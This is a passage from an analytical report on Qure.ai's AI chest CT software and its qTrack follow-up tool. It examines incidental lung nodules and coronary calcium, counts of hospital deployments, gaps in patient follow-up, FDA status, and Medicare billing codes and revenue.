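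Finding calcium can also lead to further tests. In NOTIFY-1, 15.1% of notified patients had tests for coronary disease, compared with 2.3% under usual care, while AI INFORM found no increase. One possible reason for the difference is that NOTIFY-1 also notified the patients, who may have asked for tests. Specialists disagree about whether more testing is good. The American Heart Association wants hospitals to avoid unnecessary tests, but the inpatient study of calcium proposes prompt CT angiography to look for narrowed arteries in selected patients with moderate or severe calcium. The Association's more cautious advice seems better supported for patients without symptoms, since the notification trials give no sign that the extra tests helped.

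Worry is easier to dismiss as a harm, at least for heart findings. In the ROBINSCA trial of 43,447 people, calcium screening caused no more clinically relevant anxiety than screening with ordinary risk factors, according to *Coronary artery calcium score*. But both groups were screened, so the trial doesn't show how people feel when they go to hospital with a cough and learn they have a heart problem. Waiting a year to learn whether a nodule is cancer may well cause more worry.

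*Can we revolutionize diagnostic imaging by keeping Pandora's box closed?* takes the objection furthest, comparing chance findings with the results of screening unselected, low-risk people and arguing that they generally lead to low-value and potentially harmful care. This worry is reasonable for small nodules in people who have never smoked, but less convincing for heavy coronary calcium in a 60-year-old, who would usually be given a cheap drug with well-known effects.

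### Three patients

#### A 45-year-old who has never smoked

Suppose a CT after a car accident shows a solid 4 mm nodule, and qCT Lung marks it correctly. Under the Fleischner guideline, a low-risk patient needs no routine follow-up. According to the review of benefits and harms, this is because people with the smallest nodules have no higher risk of lung cancer than people with none.

The detection is accurate, but its only effect on the patient is worry. If one such nodule in 1,000 were cancer and every patient had an extra scan, 999 patients would go through the wait and the radiation without benefit for each cancer found. The radiologist can prevent most of this by writing in the report that the nodule needs no follow-up. That advice would change if the patient had a known cancer elsewhere, because the nodule could be a sign that it had spread.

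#### A patient with a high score who already takes a statin

If a 62-year-old on a statin has a routine chest CT and qCT CAC reports a score of 650, the value of that result depends on the patient's LDL cholesterol. At 50 mg/dL, the score probably doesn't change treatment. At 60 mg/dL, the patient already meets the goal of 70, but the physician could reasonably aim for below 55 by raising the dose or adding a second drug. At 95 mg/dL, the patient misses both goals, and the case for more treatment is stronger. The evidence for intensifying treatment is weaker than the evidence for starting a statin, because NOTIFY-1 excluded patients with earlier statin prescriptions and only 7% of those in AI INFORM were on treatment at the start.

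Statins often raise the calcium score even as they stabilize the plaque, so a later scan could be misleading. Blumenthal and colleagues therefore advise against repeating calcium tests once treatment has begun, but software that runs on every chest CT will produce a new score each time. If this patient has yearly lung screening and the score rises from 650 to 720, the physician should not conclude that the statin has failed.

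#### A frail patient of 85

A CT scan after a patient's fall shows a solid 10 mm nodule and a calcium score of 900. Both results are serious and would warrant action in a healthy 65-year-old.

For the heart, the best new evidence is the STAREE trial, which the European Society of Cardiology (2026) reported on 29 August. Among 9,971 people aged 70 or over, 6.0% of those on a statin had a major cardiovascular event in about six years, compared with 8.3% on placebo, or one event prevented for every 43 people treated. But the statin did not significantly increase the share who survived without dementia or physical disability, which may matter more to this patient. The participants were about 75 on average and had no known cardiovascular disease, diabetes or dementia.

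The guideline, which came out before STAREE, allows starting a statin after 75 if the patient can expect to live at least 2.5 years, roughly the time it takes to benefit. It advises physicians to weigh frailty, other illnesses and the patient's own priorities when deciding whether to stop treatment, rather than go by age alone. A fairly robust 85-year-old with a calcium score of 900 might still choose treatment, while someone in the last year of life would gain almost nothing from it.

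The nodule may be cancer, but a cancer with a doubling time of 400 days would take just over five years to grow from 10 to 30 mm, and a frail patient could easily die of something else first. Before ordering another scan, the physician should find out whether the patient would want, and could tolerate, a biopsy and treatment, because otherwise the result would not affect any decision.

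## Use in hospitals, follow-up and payment

A nodule or calcium score can change a patient's care only if the hospital runs the software and someone acts on the result. Qure.ai's figures of more than 20 US health systems and 250 sites don't show how often that happens, because a program can be "in use" in at least five senses:

| Sense | What has happened | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared | The FDA allows the company to sell it | A clearance letter |
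| Contracted | A health system has agreed to buy it or try it | A signed agreement |
| Installed | The software is connected to the hospital's imaging system and can receive scans | A date on which it went live |
| Run on every eligible scan | The software analyzes all the scans it is cleared for | Scans analyzed, divided by scans eligible |
| Acted on | Staff use the results to decide on care | Follow-up scans, prescriptions, or recorded decisions that none is needed |

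Suppose a health system signs a contract for its 20 hospitals, installs the software at 12, and runs it on every eligible scan at 5. The company could truthfully say that 20, 12 or 5 hospitals use its software, depending on what it means by "use".

Public evidence of use is stronger for one British deployment than for any in the US. In early 2025, five imaging sites in four National Health Service trusts in south-west England installed Qure.ai's European qCT software. According to Digital Health's *AI solution to detect lung cancer launches in south west England*, it was processing about 1,200 chest CTs a week, an average of 240 per site. That volume shows routine use, but judging coverage would also require the number of eligible scans.

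### The 250 sites

Pennic refers to 250 "sites" and Imaging Technology News to 250 "hospitals". A site could also be an outpatient clinic or an imaging centre, so the two words can give very different totals. For example, AuntMinnie's *UH Cleveland Medical Center to deploy Qure.ai software* describes University Hospitals in Cleveland as a network of 21 hospitals, more than 50 health centres and outpatient facilities, and over 200 physician offices. This one customer could count as 21 sites, more than 70, or more than 270, and the last figure exceeds Qure.ai's total for the whole country. Qure.ai evidently doesn't count physician offices, but it hasn't said what it does count.

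GeekWeek's *Ponad 250 szpitali korzysta z AI. Ma pisać opisy badań za lekarzy* (2026), a Polish news report, describes Qure.ai as working with more than 20 health systems that together comprise over 250 hospitals. This wording suggests that the total may include every hospital in each system, so a system with 21 hospitals would add 21 even if only one had the software. But the article also describes the tools as in use at more than 250 hospitals, so it doesn't establish how the hospitals were counted. The average of about 12 hospitals per system is plausible on either reading.

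The figure of "250+ US hospitals" also predates the announcement. Qure.ai's homepage, *AI-Native Care Pathways*, dates it to 23 September, when the company was claiming 36 cleared findings. Those hospitals must mostly have signed up for older products, such as the X-ray and head CT programs. Some may have added qCT Lung or qCT CAC since then, but the total is not evidence that any have.

It also doesn't show that each site uses all 40 findings. A hospital that bought only qER, for instance, would have the four head CT findings that Qure.ai claims for that program and none for the chest. Even on the most generous reading, 250 hospitals is about 4% of the roughly 6,100 in the US. That is a respectable customer base for a company of this size, but using the software is far from standard practice.

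### Known US customers

The homepage shows the logos of seven US health systems under the heading "Partners and Customers", without specifying what each one uses. Other sources fill in some of the gaps:

| Health system | Public evidence of use |
|---|---|
| University Hospitals, Cleveland | qXR-LN on chest X-rays, as part of a study |
| UF Health, Florida | A University of Florida study plan for qXR-LN, with qTrack for reviewing the results |
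| Sinai Chicago | A radiologist's testimonial about qXR and qCT |
| Wellstar, MedStar Health, Orlando Health, Montrose Regional Health | Logo only |

The Cleveland evidence is the most detailed, but the extent of use there is still unclear. AuntMinnie reports a deployment across the network, while Becker's Hospital Review's *UH to study AI-powered X-ray* describes the same project as a clinical trial. Syfrah's copy of the registry entry lists a single study site. These accounts could all be true, since a network can install software widely and study it in one place, but they would lead to different counts of hospitals.

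Sinai Chicago is the only one of the seven with public evidence of using Qure.ai's CT software. In a testimonial for the company, its radiology chair, Amar Shah, praised qXR and qCT and described working with Qure.ai's engineers on the annotation tools. The qCT product he meant was probably qCT LN Quant, because the testimonial appeared when Qure.ai was advertising 26 cleared indications, a count that did not yet include qCT Lung.

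Partnerships can make the software available to many more hospitals, but they don't prove that any of them has installed it. AuntMinnie's *Strategic Radiology, Qure.ai partner to foster easier access to imaging AI* describes an agreement that lets the practices in a radiology group use Qure.ai's nodule, head CT and X-ray tools. The two organizations planned to "test, validate, and deploy" the tools together, so at that point they still had work to do before routine use.

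### Why patients miss the next scan

A patient with a 7 mm nodule may need another CT in six to twelve months. By then, the physician who ordered the first scan for a cough or after a car accident may no longer be seeing the patient. Qure.ai's article *Incidental lung nodule program for hospitals* cites studies suggesting that up to 50% of patients with incidental nodules don't get appropriate follow-up.

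"Up to 50%" describes the worst result, so the typical one may be better. Qure.ai also sells software to solve the problem, which gives it a reason to choose an alarming number. Besides patients who missed scans, the figure may include those who were scanned too early or when the guidelines didn't call for it, since their follow-up wasn't "appropriate" either.

Half the patients could miss follow-up without anyone being especially careless. Suppose follow-up takes four steps: the radiologist recommends a scan, the physician reads the recommendation, someone books the appointment, and the patient attends. If each step succeeds 84% of the time, only about 50% of patients complete all four. Raising one step to 95% increases that share to just 56%. A hospital that sends better reminders but doesn't check whether physicians read the reports will therefore see a modest gain at best.

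Nurse navigators guide patients through tests and treatment, often using spreadsheets and reminders. Qure.ai's *What nurse navigators need for better lung nodule follow up* describes hospitals that have no shared register of nodules and whose findings are scattered across several computer systems or even paper reports. The same nurses may also look after screening programmes and patients who already have cancer.

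Better detection adds to the follow-up workload. Qure.ai's article *How lung nodule tracking software supports nurse navigators* reports that studies have found the share of patients who are followed up can fall when a hospital detects more nodules without a system to manage them. This is believable, but a lower share isn't always a worse result. If a hospital goes from following up 50 of 100 patients to 64 of 160, its rate drops from 50% to 40%, yet 14 more patients get their scan. The result is worse if the extra nodules are mostly trivial and following them up displaces patients with dangerous ones. A hospital should therefore track follow-up of its high-risk patients separately.

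Coronary calcium poses a similar problem, but follow-up has a different end point. Imaging Technology News' *New Enterprise Care Completion Platform Available from Inflo Health* (2026) describes a competing follow-up product shown at the same congress as qTrack, and notes that a lung nodule and a high calcium score each have a next step that may involve several departments. Staff can confirm follow-up of a nodule by checking whether the patient had the scan. A high calcium score usually leads to a conversation about statins instead. A patient who declines them after a proper discussion has still been followed up, but software that counts only prescriptions would record the case as a failure.

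The best evidence that a hospital can improve follow-up comes from the calcium notification trials, in which physicians who were told about the calcium started or intensified treatment far more often. Those trials used a fairly simple message and did not test qTrack. Making sure a patient returns for a nodule scan in a year is also harder than writing a prescription the same day.

### How qTrack works

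According to Pennic, Qure.ai's follow-up software, qTrack, combines computer vision, large language models and AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps with some independence. qTrack compares imaging findings with the patient's electronic health record and arranges referrals and follow-up under a clinician's oversight. Imaging Technology News reports that the new version lets hospitals build, test and run their own care protocols.

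Suppose a radiologist reports a solid 7 mm nodule in a 66-year-old. The process might go roughly like this:

1. A language model extracts the nodule's size, its texture and any recommendation from the report, whatever wording the radiologist used.
2. qTrack looks in the health record for relevant history, such as smoking, a previous cancer or an earlier scan.
3. It matches the patient to the hospital's protocol, which in this case calls for a CT in six to twelve months.
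4. It sends a task to the right member of staff, who arranges the scan or refers the patient to a specialist.
5. If the patient misses the appointment, it creates another task.

GeekWeek confirms that qTrack can alert staff when a report mentions a finding that needs further tests or when a patient misses an appointment.

It is less clear where a clinician has to decide. Pennic calls the referrals "clinician-overseen", which could mean that a clinician approves each one before it goes out, or only that a clinician can look through them afterwards. Approving each referral takes more time than reviewing them afterwards, but it catches mistakes before the patient hears about them. A hospital would need to settle this before switching the software on. It could sensibly choose differently for different tasks, since telling a patient that they need to see a cancer specialist is riskier than sending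 a reminder about an agreed appointment.

The more serious errors are those that produce no task, because nobody then has a reason to check. A language model might, for example, miss a nodule mentioned in a long report about a broken hip. If it instead mistakes "stable for five years" for a new nodule, a nurse will probably notice when the task arrives. A hospital can test for such missed nodules by having someone read a random sample of the reports from which qTrack created no task. Results from another hospital are only a partial guide, since each can write its own protocols.

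#### Regulatory status

qTrack is not among the nine devices in the company's FDA records, which run to January 2026. Imaging Technology News (2025) nevertheless includes it in a description of Qure.ai's "FDA-cleared lung cancer solutions", beside qXR-LN and qCT LN Quant. The phrase is accurate for those two programs and misleading for qTrack.

Hospitals' use of qTrack without a clearance may be legal, because US law excludes some software from the definition of a medical device, including software for administrative tasks such as scheduling. It also excludes some software that makes recommendations to physicians, provided that the software doesn't analyze medical images and the physician can review the basis for each recommendation. Booking appointments and reminding staff probably fall outside FDA regulation, but estimating a patient's cancer risk from an image would fall within it. Since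 qTrack combines several functions, regulation may apply to some and not others.

There is no FDA summary of how often qTrack misses a nodule in a report or proposes the wrong next step. A hospital has to get that information from the company or collect it itself.

#### Results so far

Qure.ai's published figures mostly measure activity. According to company figures reported by GeekWeek, its lung platform analyzed about 1.1 million imaging exams in a year and identified about 64,000 incidental nodules, or roughly 6 per 100 exams. Five US health systems have used qTrack to coordinate care for more than 12,500 patients, an average of more than 2,500 per system. These five are at most a quarter of the 20 or more systems that Qure.ai counts as customers.

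Dividing 12,500 by 64,000 does not give the share of patients who were followed up. The 64,000 figure counts nodules rather than patients and may include other countries, and many small nodules need no follow-up. The 12,500 figure counts patients who entered the system, some of whom may never have had the recommended scan.

Qure.ai has also claimed that qTrack facilitates follow-up for 78% of patients with incidental nodules, but it gives no comparison group, and "facilitates" could mean as little as sending a reminder. If it means that 78% had the right scan on time, that would be a good result compared with a hospital that follows up only half. Even then, hospitals willing to buy tracking software may already have had better follow-up than average.

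A planned study at the University of Florida could provide better evidence, although its design has some weaknesses. MedPath's *Assessing AI for Detecting Lung Nodules and Cancer* describes a comparison of 200,000 chest X-rays or patients (the entry gives only the number) from before and after the hospital starts using qXR-LN. The researchers will measure nodule detection, the share of lung cancers diagnosed through the nodule clinic, and how many cancers are at an early stage. The study will include adults aged 35 and over, and had not started recruiting at the time of the entry.

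The main problem is that the researchers will count nodules differently in the two periods. For the earlier period, they will use radiology reports, and a research associate will confirm the result. For the later period, they will use nodules that qXR-LN marks and radiologists then review in qTrack. Suppose radiologists see 100 nodules in each period but mention only 80 in their reports because the other 20 look harmless. If they accept all 100 when the software marks them, detection will appear to rise by 25% even though they have seen nothing new.

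The study will also record why patients drop out of the nodule clinic's follow-up, which would help show which step fails most often. But the researchers plan to collect those reasons only for the later period, when the software is in place, so they won't be able to learn whether fewer patients drop out than before.

### Drafting X-ray reports

Qure.ai's other new product at the congress was its report-drafting tool, which has no FDA clearance. Imaging Technology News reports that the company plans to extend it from chest X-rays to other types of scan.

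The drafting tool and qTrack both involve generated or extracted text, but the drafting tool works before the radiologist signs the report and qTrack mostly works afterwards. An error in the draft could therefore carry over into follow-up. If a draft left out a nodule and a hurried radiologist signed it, qTrack would find nothing in the report to act on. Running a cleared detector such as qXR-LN separately on the same X-ray would give the hospital another chance to catch the nodule, provided that qTrack also received the detector's result.

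Warier told Imaging Technology News that "accuracy alone does not translate into better patient outcomes". He was promoting qTrack, but the trials of screening and calcium notification support his point. qTrack should also be judged by patient outcomes, and the published figures don't yet show that it improves them.

### Codes, coverage and payment

Qure.ai's announcement also covers billing. According to Hall, the company says that hospitals can report qCT Lung for Medicare patients under the codes 0721T and 0722T, and qCT CAC under G0680. Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. A billing code doesn't guarantee that it will pay, because three separate things have to be in place:

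- A code identifies the service on a claim.
- Coverage is the insurer's decision that it will pay for the service for a particular kind of patient.
- Payment is the amount, and whether the hospital gets it separately or as part of the fee for something else.

Pennic notes that use of the three codes is "subject to applicable payer coverage and documentation criteria". An insurer could refuse a correctly coded claim because the patient's record doesn't show why the analysis was necessary. It could also cover the analysis but consider it part of the CT scan and pay the hospital nothing extra.

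The lung codes are Category III codes in CPT, the American Medical Association's list of medical services. Category III codes are temporary codes for new and emerging services, and the association can issue one without proof that the service helps patients. They exist mainly to let insurers and researchers see how often physicians use a new technology.

Both lung codes describe quantitative tissue characterization on CT, in which software calculates properties of the tissue from the image. Code 0721T is for analyzing a scan the patient had earlier. Code 0722T is for analysis done along with a new scan, and the hospital bills it in addition to the CT. A hospital should therefore use only one of the codes for each analysis of a scan, and adding the two payments together would double the apparent revenue.

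G0680 is a code from HCPCS, the list Medicare uses for services and supplies that CPT doesn't describe in the way Medicare needs. The G means that the government created the code. Pennic describes it as a code for coronary artery calcium analysis. Before budgeting for the revenue, a hospital should check whether the code covers routine chest scans as well as dedicated heart scans.

Medical Device Developments' *Qure AI gets FDA nod for AI powered chest CT solution* reports that Qure.ai already expected code 0722T to apply to qCT LN Quant, so the lung codes are not a new advantage of qCT Lung. qCT Lung could still lead to many more claims, because it finds nodules by itself.

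The codes also don't cover every patient. Qure.ai refers specifically to Medicare's hospital outpatient payments. For admitted Medicare patients, the hospital generally gets a fixed sum for the whole stay, so analyzing a scan adds a cost but no revenue. Private insurers make their own decisions and often refuse to pay for Category III services because they regard them as unproven. Opportunistic use is also a problem because Medicare usually pays for services that a patient's symptoms or condition make necessary and covers screening only in specified cases. If a patient has a CT for a cough and nobody asked for a calcium score, the hospital may struggle to justify the claim.

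### The revenue from one scan

For a scan that the hospital analyzes with both programs, the gross revenue is

$$R = L + C$$

where *L* is the payment under whichever lung code applies and *C* is the payment for calcium. The announcement gives the codes without Medicare's rates for 2026 or 2027, and those rates are what a hospital would need for a real budget. In 2023, Medicare paid about $650 under either lung code. It had put them in a band for new technologies costing $601 to $700, where it pays the midpoint until it has enough claims to work out the actual cost. The rate can change when that happens.

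If the payment were $650 for the lung analysis and $100 (an invented figure) for the calcium analysis, the hospital would receive $750 on top of the fee for the CT. Under Medicare, the patient normally owes 20% of an outpatient charge, here $150, unless other insurance covers it. A second analysis can therefore cost the patient money even if it requires no extra imaging.

The average revenue per scan would be much lower. Suppose the hospital runs both programs on 1,000 chest CTs, and 400 of them belong to Medicare outpatients for whom it can submit claims. Half of those 400 have a nodule. The hospital probably can't claim for characterizing a nodule in the other half, because there is nothing to characterize. If Medicare accepts three-quarters of the claims and nobody else pays, the sums are:

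| | Claims submitted | Claims paid | Rate | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung nodules | 200 | 150 | $650 | $97,500 |
| Coronary calcium | 400 | 300 | $100 | $30,000 |
| Total | 600 | 450 | | $127,500 |

Revenue would average $127.50 per scan, about a sixth of the $750 for a scan on which Medicare pays both claims. If Qure.ai charged a hypothetical $40 for every scan, the software would cost $40,000, leaving $87,500 from which the hospital would have to pay for billing staff, the radiologists' extra time and follow-up. The amount left depends heavily on the payment for the lung claim. If that payment were $150 instead of $650, total revenue would be $52,500, with $12,500 left after the software charge.

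### Whether payment per scan is a good idea

The case for reimbursing hospitals is that they otherwise bear the cost of software that mostly benefits others. If a hospital spends $40,000 to find calcium and prevents a heart attack five years later, the patient and the insurer gain, but the hospital gets nothing back. Wealthy hospitals may buy the software anyway to improve their care or reputation, but smaller ones may not, even though they are less likely to have a chest specialist who would spot a faint nodule. The surplus in the example above would also pay for much of the salary of a nurse navigator, without whom many of the nodules might never be followed up with a scan.

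Separate payment could also help researchers gather evidence, because they could link the codes in Medicare claims to patients' later scans, biopsies and deaths. Without it, hospitals have little reason to use the codes, so researchers would struggle to tell from claims which patients had the analysis.

The argument against these payments is that a hospital earns the same amount whether or not the analysis changes anything. If two hospitals each submitted the claims in the table, they would receive the same software payments even if one followed up 90% of the patients who needed it and the other 40%. Medicare also pays the same whether only the software detected a nodule or the radiologist had already measured it.

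A payment for each scan with a nodule could reward oversensitive software. If a lower detection threshold raised the number of Medicare patients with a reported nodule from 200 to 240, the hospital would earn another $19,500 at the same rates. The extra nodules would tend to be the smallest, which rarely need follow-up. Radiologists have to confirm the software's marks, and few would knowingly report false nodules for money, but a hospital choosing between two settings would have a financial reason to prefer the more sensitive one.

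The argument for payment seems stronger for nodule measurement than for calcium scoring. Nodule growth is difficult to measure by eye, and an accurate volume can spare a patient a biopsy. A radiologist can already grade coronary calcium by eye at no extra charge. In the notification trials, alerting physicians changed treatment, not scoring alone, so paying for a score without an alert would fund the less useful part of the process.

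Medicare could reduce the problem by requiring hospitals to report what happened after each analysis. Paying only for completed scans would be a mistake, because it would encourage hospitals to scan people who don't need scans. A better measure would be the share of patients for whom a clinician had recorded a decision within a set time, including a decision to do nothing. The 45-year-old with a harmless 4 mm nodule would then count toward that share if a clinician recorded in time that no further scan was needed.
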